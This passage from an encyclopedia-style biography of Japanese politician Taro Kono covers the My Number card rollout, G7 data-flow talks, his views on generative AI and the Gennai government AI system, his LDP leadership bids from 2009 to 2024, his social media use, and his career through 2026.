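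A government-wide check, largely complete by December 2023, found more than 8,300 wrong links among about 82 million records, or roughly 0.01 percent. This supports Kono's account of the scale of the problem. His distinction between human error and the system is weaker, at least for the bank accounts, because the agency had designed a registration process that depended on every user remembering to log out, and he had set a deadline that brought more people to the terminals.

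The government kept to its plan. Insurers stopped issuing the old health cards on 2 December 2024, two months after Kono left office, and the last of them expired a year later. The health ministry then let clinics accept expired cards for a time in 2026. People who have not registered a My Number card for health insurance receive a paper or plastic certificate that works much like the old card, so the change was less absolute than Kono's announcement had suggested. Patients were slow to switch while he was minister, using the My Number card for about 4 percent of insurance checks in December 2023 and about 14 percent in September 2024.

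### Data flows and the G7

Abroad, Kono spent much of his time on Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), a proposal Japan made during its 2019 G20 presidency to let data cross borders while protecting privacy and security. This is difficult because governments restrict data for different reasons. Some require companies to store it inside the country, and privacy laws differ, so a company may be unable to move customer records between its own offices in different countries.

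Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, and the group's digital ministers met at Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. In *April 30th Press Conference*, Kono described an agreement to set up a permanent body for Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) within a year. It would work on storage requirements, governments' access to private data, compatible privacy rules and data sharing between companies. Japan proposed that it begin with a database of national data rules and a scheme for testing privacy technology. Kono called it the first international organisation for data to combine governments and the private sector under a permanent secretariat. The result was a more modest programme with a panel of experts inside the OECD, an existing organisation of mostly rich countries.

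The McCain Institute, an American foreign-policy organisation, made Kono an honorary fellow that May for his work on data flows. At an event the institute co-hosted in Tokyo in June 2024, he blamed distrust between countries mainly on a misunderstanding of how "big data and AI" were changing geopolitics, according to the McCain Institute (2024).

### Generative AI

Italy's privacy regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its public release. On 7 April, reporters asked Kono about the ban. According to a machine-made summary of the Digital Agency's *河野大臣記者会見(令和5年4月7日)* (2023) ("Minister Kono's press conference, 7 April 2023"), he discussed it as a question of compliance with European data-protection law and added that the G7 digital ministers would take up AI. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, said the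 same day that Japan wanted to lead the international discussion.

Matsumoto was the more important minister on AI regulation. At the G7 meeting in Takasaki, Japan and the United States were wary of regulation, while European governments wanted freedom to impose their own strict rules. Drafts had committed the G7 to aim for consistent AI rules, but the Europeans resisted and the wording disappeared, according to a Yomiuri Shimbun report carried by Asia News Network (2023). On Japan's initiative, the ministers settled for "interoperability", which means that national rules can differ as long as they work together. Kono's account of the meeting was mostly about data. He warned that AI trained on false information could spread fake news and throw societies into chaos, and that careless handling of personal data could violate human rights. He presented Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) as part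 of the answer.

At home the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office coordinated AI policy. An aide to Kishida, Hideki Murai, led a team of officials from several ministries. The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts chaired by the computer scientist Yutaka Matsuo, first met on 11 May 2023, and Kono sent a deputy. The ministers submitted their remarks in writing to save time, and his are in the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) ("Summary of the first AI Strategy Council meeting"). He gave his agency the jobs of working out how officials should use AI and preparing government data for AI systems. He also listed problems that others had raised, including the spread of errors and bias, harm to democracy and the shortage of data in languages other than English.

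Kono made his best-known remark on the subject later that month, when he told Bloomberg that he had asked ChatGPT about himself and it had wrongly identified him as prime minister. He had failed to win that job in 2021. He concluded that people needed to be careful, but he still wanted Japan to adopt the technology. He did not regard robots as a threat to Japanese workers because the population was shrinking, according to the South China Morning Post's *He’s the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*. He said the government was talking to Microsoft and other companies about data sets, because a small body of Japanese text could skew the results.

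He made his fullest case for AI in government in a Jiji Press interview, which Arab News published on 22 June as *Generative AI use by govt staff has “big benefit* (2023). He said officials could use a chatbot to turn a long white paper into a summary or slides. It might also draft the statements ministers read out in the Diet, though he expected the drafts to be cautious and dull. Officials could then spend their time deciding how much further the minister should go, which he considered the real work. He had used ChatGPT to write a speech congratulating a former member of the upper house on an honour, and thought the result very good.

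Kono told Jiji that Europe wanted to restrict the use of training data to protect privacy and human rights. He said Japan, the United States and Britain would restrict it only where necessary, because they put development first. He wanted Japan to have its own AI. He said that if people spreading false information evaded the rules, governments would have to fight back with technology. He thought the benefits of AI would "far outweigh" the drawbacks, at least for officials, if they handled data carefully.

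Disinformation was the gravest danger Kono raised in these statements. He did not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI or whether someone might use it to cause mass casualties. Both were already subjects of public debate in 2023, but he spoke mainly as the minister responsible for data and office work.

In practice, the agency moved cautiously. In the fiscal year that began in April 2023, it tested generative AI on administrative tasks and held workshops with the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs to find uses for it. Ministries agreed on common rules for chatbots, chiefly to stop confidential information from leaking, and collected applications from offices that wanted to use them. The agency also drafted a guidebook on the risks of text-generating AI. When Kono left, officials still had no common AI system of the kind he had described to Jiji.

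### The AI law and Gennai

The Diet passed Japan's first AI law in May 2025, under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, when Kono was no longer in the cabinet. The law promotes AI research and use, requires the government to draw up a national plan and sets no penalties for companies. This is close to the light regulation Kono had described in 2023, but that was the government's general approach. The minister for science and technology policy, Minoru Kiuchi, presented the law's next steps to the AI Strategy Council that June, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) ("Summary of the 14th AI Strategy Council meeting"). The cabinet adopted the national plan in December.

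In May 2025 the Digital Agency gave its staff a system called Gennai, named after the eighteenth-century inventor Hiraga Gennai. The agency's programmers built it around commercial AI models. It offers a chatbot, tools for translation and summaries, and specialised programs for searching past answers given in the Diet or researching the law.

About 950 of the agency's 1,200 staff used the generative AI system Gennai in its first three months, more than 65,000 times in all, or an average of 70 times each. According to the Digital Agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025) ("Use of generative AI by Digital Agency staff"), 184 people used it at least 100 times in that period and 178 used it fewer than five times. Half of the section chiefs never used it. In a survey, 87 of 110 respondents said it made their work more efficient, though people who liked the system may have been more likely to reply.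 Several complained that its models were older and weaker than those they used at home.

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, ordered ministries to make full use of Gennai and to open it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026. The trial that began that month is meant to reach about 180,000 people across all ministries. About 100,000 had access by 29 May, according to the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026) ("Rollout of the government AI Gennai"). The agency has also hired five Japanese companies to supply language models, which it is testing on government work.

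The agency is now developing a tool to draft answers to questions in the Diet, a use of AI similar to one Kono suggested in 2023. Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister under Takaichi, told an upper house committee on 3 April 2026 that he wanted to be among the first to use it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses* (2026).

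## Leadership bids, social media and his career since 2024

Kono lost his third LDP leadership election in 2024, four days before he left the Digital Agency. In his 2009 and 2021 bids he had been more popular with party members than with lawmakers, but by 2024 he had lost the members' support too.

### How the party votes

A candidate needs nominations from 20 LDP lawmakers. In a full election, each lawmaker has one vote, and the party allocates an equal number of votes according to how its dues-paying members voted nationwide. *Factbox-Japan's ruling party votes for new leader. What's next for new PM* explains that the party allocates the members' votes by the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to turn vote shares into parliamentary seats. A candidate who wins more than half of the combined total becomes party president.

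If no candidate wins a majority in the first round, the top two go to a run-off. Lawmakers vote again, but party members do not. Instead, each of the 47 prefectural chapters has one vote, which goes to whichever finalist did better among its members in the first round. According to *A Primer for the LDP Presidential Election* (2024), the members' side had 367 of 734 votes (half) in the first round in 2024, but only 47 of 414 (about 11 percent) in the run-off.

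The run-off used to give lawmakers even more weight. In 2012 only they could vote in it, and Shinzo Abe beat Shigeru Ishiba by 108 votes to 89 after trailing him by 141 to 199 in the first round.

According to Asia News Network's *Japan’s ruling party presidential race could hinge on rank-and-file voters*, the party can choose a "simplified" election when a president leaves mid-term, with one vote for each lawmaker and three for each chapter. It did so in 2020, when Suga succeeded Abe. Kono did not stand that year, and the format would not have suited him.

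### The 2009 bid

The LDP had just lost power in the general election of 30 August 2009, and Taro Aso had resigned as its president. The party had only 199 lawmakers left, while its local chapters had 300 votes in the race to replace him, so a candidate could, unusually, win without the support of most of the party's lawmakers.

Kono, then 46, ran on generational change. His main opponent was Sadakazu Tanigaki, a 64-year-old former finance minister who called for party unity and had the support of senior leaders. The third candidate, Yasutoshi Nishimura, was also 46 and had just won his third term. Observing Japan's *The LDP race begins* (2009) described the contest as more open than Tanigaki's backing suggested, citing a Yomiuri poll that put Tanigaki at 34 percent and Kono at 33.

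Tanigaki won the election on 28 September with 300 votes, against 144 for Kono and 54 for Nishimura, the Japan Times (2009) reported. He took about 60 percent of both the lawmakers' votes and the local votes. Kono won 109 of the 300 local votes, or 36 percent, but only 35 lawmakers' votes, or 18 percent, fewer than Nishimura. Kono would have lost even with all of Nishimura's votes, since the two men had only 198 between them. A Japan Times editorial said that many in the party apparently saw Tanigaki as a safe choice after its crushing defeat.

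### The 2021 bid

Kono had a much better chance in 2021. Suga announced on 3 September that he would not seek another term, and Kono, his vaccine minister, was widely reported to be his preferred successor. Ishiba endorsed Kono, as did Shinjiro Koizumi, the environment minister and son of the former prime minister. All three were popular with the public and were seen as reformers. Ishiba called the campaign a battle against the old LDP.

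Kono's platform was less rebellious than that suggests. He accepted that Japan should restart reactors that had passed safety checks, though he still wanted to end the nuclear fuel cycle. His boldest proposal was a tax-funded guaranteed minimum pension, which his rivals attacked as unaffordable. He also supported same-sex marriage and separate surnames for married couples, both unpopular with the party's conservatives.

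Kono's own faction did not unite behind him. Aso reportedly thought it was too early for Kono to run and left members free to choose. Only three of Kono's nominators came from the Aso faction, while four of Kishida's 20 did, including Aso's brother-in-law, Shunichi Suzuki. Kishida also led a faction with some 46 members, by the Lowy Institute's count. Abe, still the party's most powerful conservative, backed Sanae Takaichi. The fourth candidate was Seiko Noda, a former communications minister.

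Polls in the last week put Kono at about 47 percent, with no rival above 28. GR Japan, a government-affairs consultancy, gives the votes on 29 September as follows.

| Candidate | First round: lawmakers | First round: members | First round: total | Run-off: lawmakers | Run-off: chapters | Run-off: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fumio Kishida | 146 | 110 | 256 | 249 | 8 | 257 |
| Taro Kono | 86 | 169 | 255 | 131 | 39 | 170 |
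| Sanae Takaichi | 114 | 74 | 188 | – | – | – |
| Seiko Noda | 34 | 29 | 63 | – | – | – |

Kono won 335,046 members' ballots, or 44 percent, against 29 percent for Kishida. But only 86 lawmakers voted for him, fewer than for Takaichi. To win outright, he would have needed 296 of the 382 votes allotted to members, or about 77 percent, which was never likely with four candidates.

The one-vote gap in the first round made the contest look closer than it was. Takaichi and Noda had won the votes of 148 lawmakers in that round. In the run-off, Kishida gained 103 lawmakers' votes and Kono gained 45, and Nation Thailand's *Kishida elected as LDP president, set to become Japan’s new PM* (2021) judged that many of Takaichi's supporters had moved to Kishida. Kono carried 39 of the 47 chapters, but he would have lost by 249 votes to 178 even if he had carried them all. The rules hurt him badly, but he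 needed more support from lawmakers under any system that gave them a substantial say.

GR Japan found several reasons why Kono lacked support among lawmakers. He performed poorly in the televised debates. Koizumi and Ishiba endorsed him late and brought few lawmakers with them, because Koizumi had no faction behind him and Ishiba had openly opposed Abe. Younger members saw Koizumi as a rival. Older members feared that Kono would be unpredictable, and junior members expected more influence under Kishida, who was known for listening, than under Kono, who preferred to make decisions from the top. The party's ratings had also recovered after Suga said he was leaving, so lawmakers who might have reluctantly voted for a popular leader, with a general election only weeks away, no longer had to.

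Kishida made Kono the party's head of public relations on 1 October, a modest job for someone who had nearly won the first round. A month later Kono held his seat with almost 80 percent of the vote.

### The 2024 bid

Kishida announced on 14 August 2024 that he would not seek re-election. A scandal over unreported political funds had ruined his ratings and led most of the factions to dissolve, though Aso's survived. Kono had told Aso in June that he wanted to run, and in August reportedly said he would do so with or without Aso's support. He declared his candidacy on 26 August, the first member of the cabinet to enter the race.

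This time Kono campaigned more on discipline than on change. He wanted to restore order to the public finances and said lawmakers involved in the scandal should return the money. In July he had urged the Bank of Japan to raise interest rates, arguing that a stronger yen would lower food and energy prices. He proposed labour-market reform, a digital safety net and letting people stand for election at 18. He also wanted to abolish the year-end adjustment, in which employers settle their staff's income tax, which would have required most employees to file their own returns. He wanted the constitution to recognise collective self-defence, the right to help an ally under attack, and called for a debate on acquiring nuclear-powered submarines.

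The Japan Times counted him among the three candidates who had the most to say about energy. He had changed his position on nuclear power again, and now argued that Japan would need its reactors to meet the growing demand for electricity from data centres and AI.

On 27 September Kono came eighth of nine, ahead of only Katsunobu Kato, with 22 lawmakers' votes and 8 of the votes allocated from party members' ballots. Each candidate needed 20 nominators and could also vote, so he can have won over hardly any lawmakers beyond his existing supporters. His support fell far more among party members, from whom he received 14,971 ballots, about 2 percent of the total and less than a twentieth of what he had won three years before. For the first time he did worse among members than among lawmakers.

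One explanation for his decline is his record as digital minister, above all the My Number card errors and the end of the ordinary health insurance card. The timing of his fall in the polls fits this explanation. In September 2022, a month after he took the job, he was the most popular choice for next prime minister in a Mainichi poll, with 14 percent. By February 2024, after the errors had come to light, he had 7 percent and Ishiba had 25. Two days before the vote, the Japan Times (2024) also attributed his decline partly to dissatisfaction with his policies as digital minister. But his support in the polls fell by half, much less than his vote did.

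Rival reformers account for more of the fall in Kono's support. Ishiba and Koizumi had both backed him in 2021, but in 2024 they ran themselves. Suga backed Koizumi, whose constituency is also in Kanagawa, so Kono had to compete for votes in his home prefecture too. Ishiba won 108 of the members' votes and Koizumi 61, a total of 169, the same number Kono had won with their support in 2021. The match is partly luck, as the total number of members' votes had changed slightly and nobody can trace individual voters. Still, it suggests that much of Kono's support in 2021 came from members who wanted a reformer, and that in 2024 they had two others to choose from.

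Aso's part is harder to assess. The day after Kono declared, Aso told his faction that he would personally back Kono but that members could support other candidates. Kono became the only candidate with a faction's official support, at a time when factions were in disgrace, but he gained little from it. The faction had more than 50 members, and most of them must have voted for someone else. Kono promised to leave the faction if he became prime minister and to ignore factions when choosing a cabinet, which is unlikely to have encouraged its members to work for him. Just before the vote, reports appeared that Aso was supporting Takaichi, and Kono denounced them as election interference. A firmer instruction from Aso might have lifted Kono a few places, but it could not have won back 320,000 party members, some of whom may have been put off by his association with Aso.

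The Japan Times also cited fading interest in his public image, which is difficult to separate from the other causes. He had been in the cabinet for most of the previous nine years and had spent the last two defending an unpopular programme. His fluent English and dislike of fax machines were no longer novel. My Number seems to have weakened him first, and the entry of Koizumi and Ishiba then gave his remaining supporters other candidates to back.

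### From the newsletter to X

Kono had an online following before any of these campaigns. He set up a website for the 1996 election and later started an email newsletter called *Gomame no hagishiri*, "the gnashing of a small dried sardine's teeth", a Japanese idiom for the indignation of someone too weak to do anything about it. The name suited a backbencher who was usually in a minority, and he kept it for his blog. He was also the only Japanese lawmaker who ran a web page in Korean.

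His Japanese account on Twitter, now X, still has *gomame* in its username. It had more than two million followers when he ran in 2021 and about 2.5 million in 2024. He also has a much smaller account in English, which he used as foreign and defence minister mainly to post about his meetings and official statements.

The Japanese account is much less formal. Kono became known for searching for his own name and replying to people who had not expected him to see their posts. He encouraged students before exams, joked with strangers and posted pictures of his meals and travels. He kept this up after leaving the cabinet. In July 2025 he was chief attendant to the Emperor and Empress on their state visit to Mongolia, and shared parts of the trip with his followers.

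During the vaccine rollout he used the account to announce deliveries, explain who could book and correct rumours. In June 2021 he published a long post on his website rebutting vaccine misinformation, including the claim that the vaccines caused infertility. It is hard to say how many people he persuaded, since those who followed a minister for vaccine news were probably already willing to be vaccinated.

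Kono's social media following did not turn into votes inside the party either. About 1.06 million people were entitled to vote as LDP members in the 2024 leadership election, fewer than half the number who followed Kono, so most of his followers could not vote.

Kono's online habits sometimes got him into trouble. In November 2023, when he was digital minister, he was questioned in an upper house committee by Kiyomi Tsujimoto, an opposition politician who had attacked him over his press conferences as foreign minister. She asked him who had been foreign minister in March 2019. Kono had held the post himself at the time, but he reached for his smartphone to look up the answer, and the chairman told him to put it away.

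### Blocking critics

Kono also blocked people on Twitter, which stopped them from replying to him and from reading his posts while logged in. This became an issue during the 2021 campaign, when the hashtag "Blocked by Mr. Kono" trended. Some of those who complained said they had only disagreed with him.

Critics argued that a minister who used his account to announce policy and vaccine news should not decide which citizens could read it or reply. US courts had accepted a similar argument about Donald Trump's account in 2018 and 2019, although the Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 2021 because Trump had left office. Kono replied that he blocked accounts that abused him, and that nobody should have to put up with abuse from strangers online.

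That answer is fair for insults, but it doesn't address people who were merely critical, and Kono alone decided which was which. Blocking did limited practical harm, since blocked users could still read his posts by logging out, and government websites carried the official vaccine information. The political harm was probably greater, because he was campaigning to lead the country as a politician who talked directly to the public, and the hashtag was full of people he had blocked.

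### Since October 2024

Ishiba, who had beaten Takaichi in the 2024 run-off, called a general election for that October. The LDP and its coalition partner lost their majority in the lower house. Kono won his seat for the tenth time, by a smaller margin than before. In November he became deputy to Seiji Kihara, who ran the party's election strategy, and in February 2025 he started a study group on social security, a subject he had pursued since he attacked the 2004 pension reform. He also repeated his call for higher interest rates that year.

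After the coalition lost its upper house majority in July 2025, Kono offered his resignation from the election post and said that the party's secretary-general, Hiroshi Moriyama, should resign too. He thought Ishiba could stay, because Japan was negotiating tariffs with the United States. Ishiba announced on 7 September that he would resign. Two days later, Kono told Bloomberg that he was "sleeping on" whether to run to replace Ishiba.

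Kono decided not to run and endorsed Koizumi. He wanted the LDP to remain a party of the centre or centre-right, and Koizumi, who was trying to win over conservatives, could benefit from an ally with a reputation as a moderate. The party held a full election, with 295 votes each for lawmakers and members. According to *A Primer for the 2025 LDP Presidential Election* (2025), this format was likely to help candidates with a strong public profile. Koizumi lost the run-off to Takaichi on 4 October by 156 votes to 185.

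In late December 2025 Kono led a delegation to Taiwan, where he met President Lai Ching-te and Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung. Takaichi's comments on Taiwan in November had set off a dispute with China. Kono won his district again in the February 2026 general election, with 62.5 percent of the vote. In March the LDP put him in charge of its International Bureau, a job he had first held more than a decade earlier, when the party was in opposition.

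On 30 July 2026 Takaichi told senior party figures that she wanted to cut the consumption tax on food and drink from 8 percent to 1 percent the following April. Kono told reporters in the Diet the same day that he opposed the cut, according to a Kyodo News report carried by ifeng. He said the government had not found the money and shops might not pass the cut on to customers. He preferred payments to people on low and middle incomes. He also warned that if investors lost confidence in Japan's finances, the yen could weaken further and interest rates could rise.

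Aso also disliked the tax cut but had said he would not stand in the way once the prime minister made it official policy. Despite Kono's objection six days earlier, the party's general council unanimously approved the plan on 5 August and the cabinet endorsed it the same day, as AsiaOne's *Japan's government approves Takaichi's costly food tax cut despite fiscal concerns* (2026) reported.

Takaichi kept most of the party's senior leadership when she announced a new executive team on 16 September, according to News On Japan's *Takaichi Retains Core LDP Team*. It is unclear whether Kono kept the International Bureau, which ranks below those posts. When the Diet began debating the tax bill in October, Takaichi said the cut would last two years and would not be extended for economic reasons, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi says consumption tax cut will not be extended for economic reasons*.
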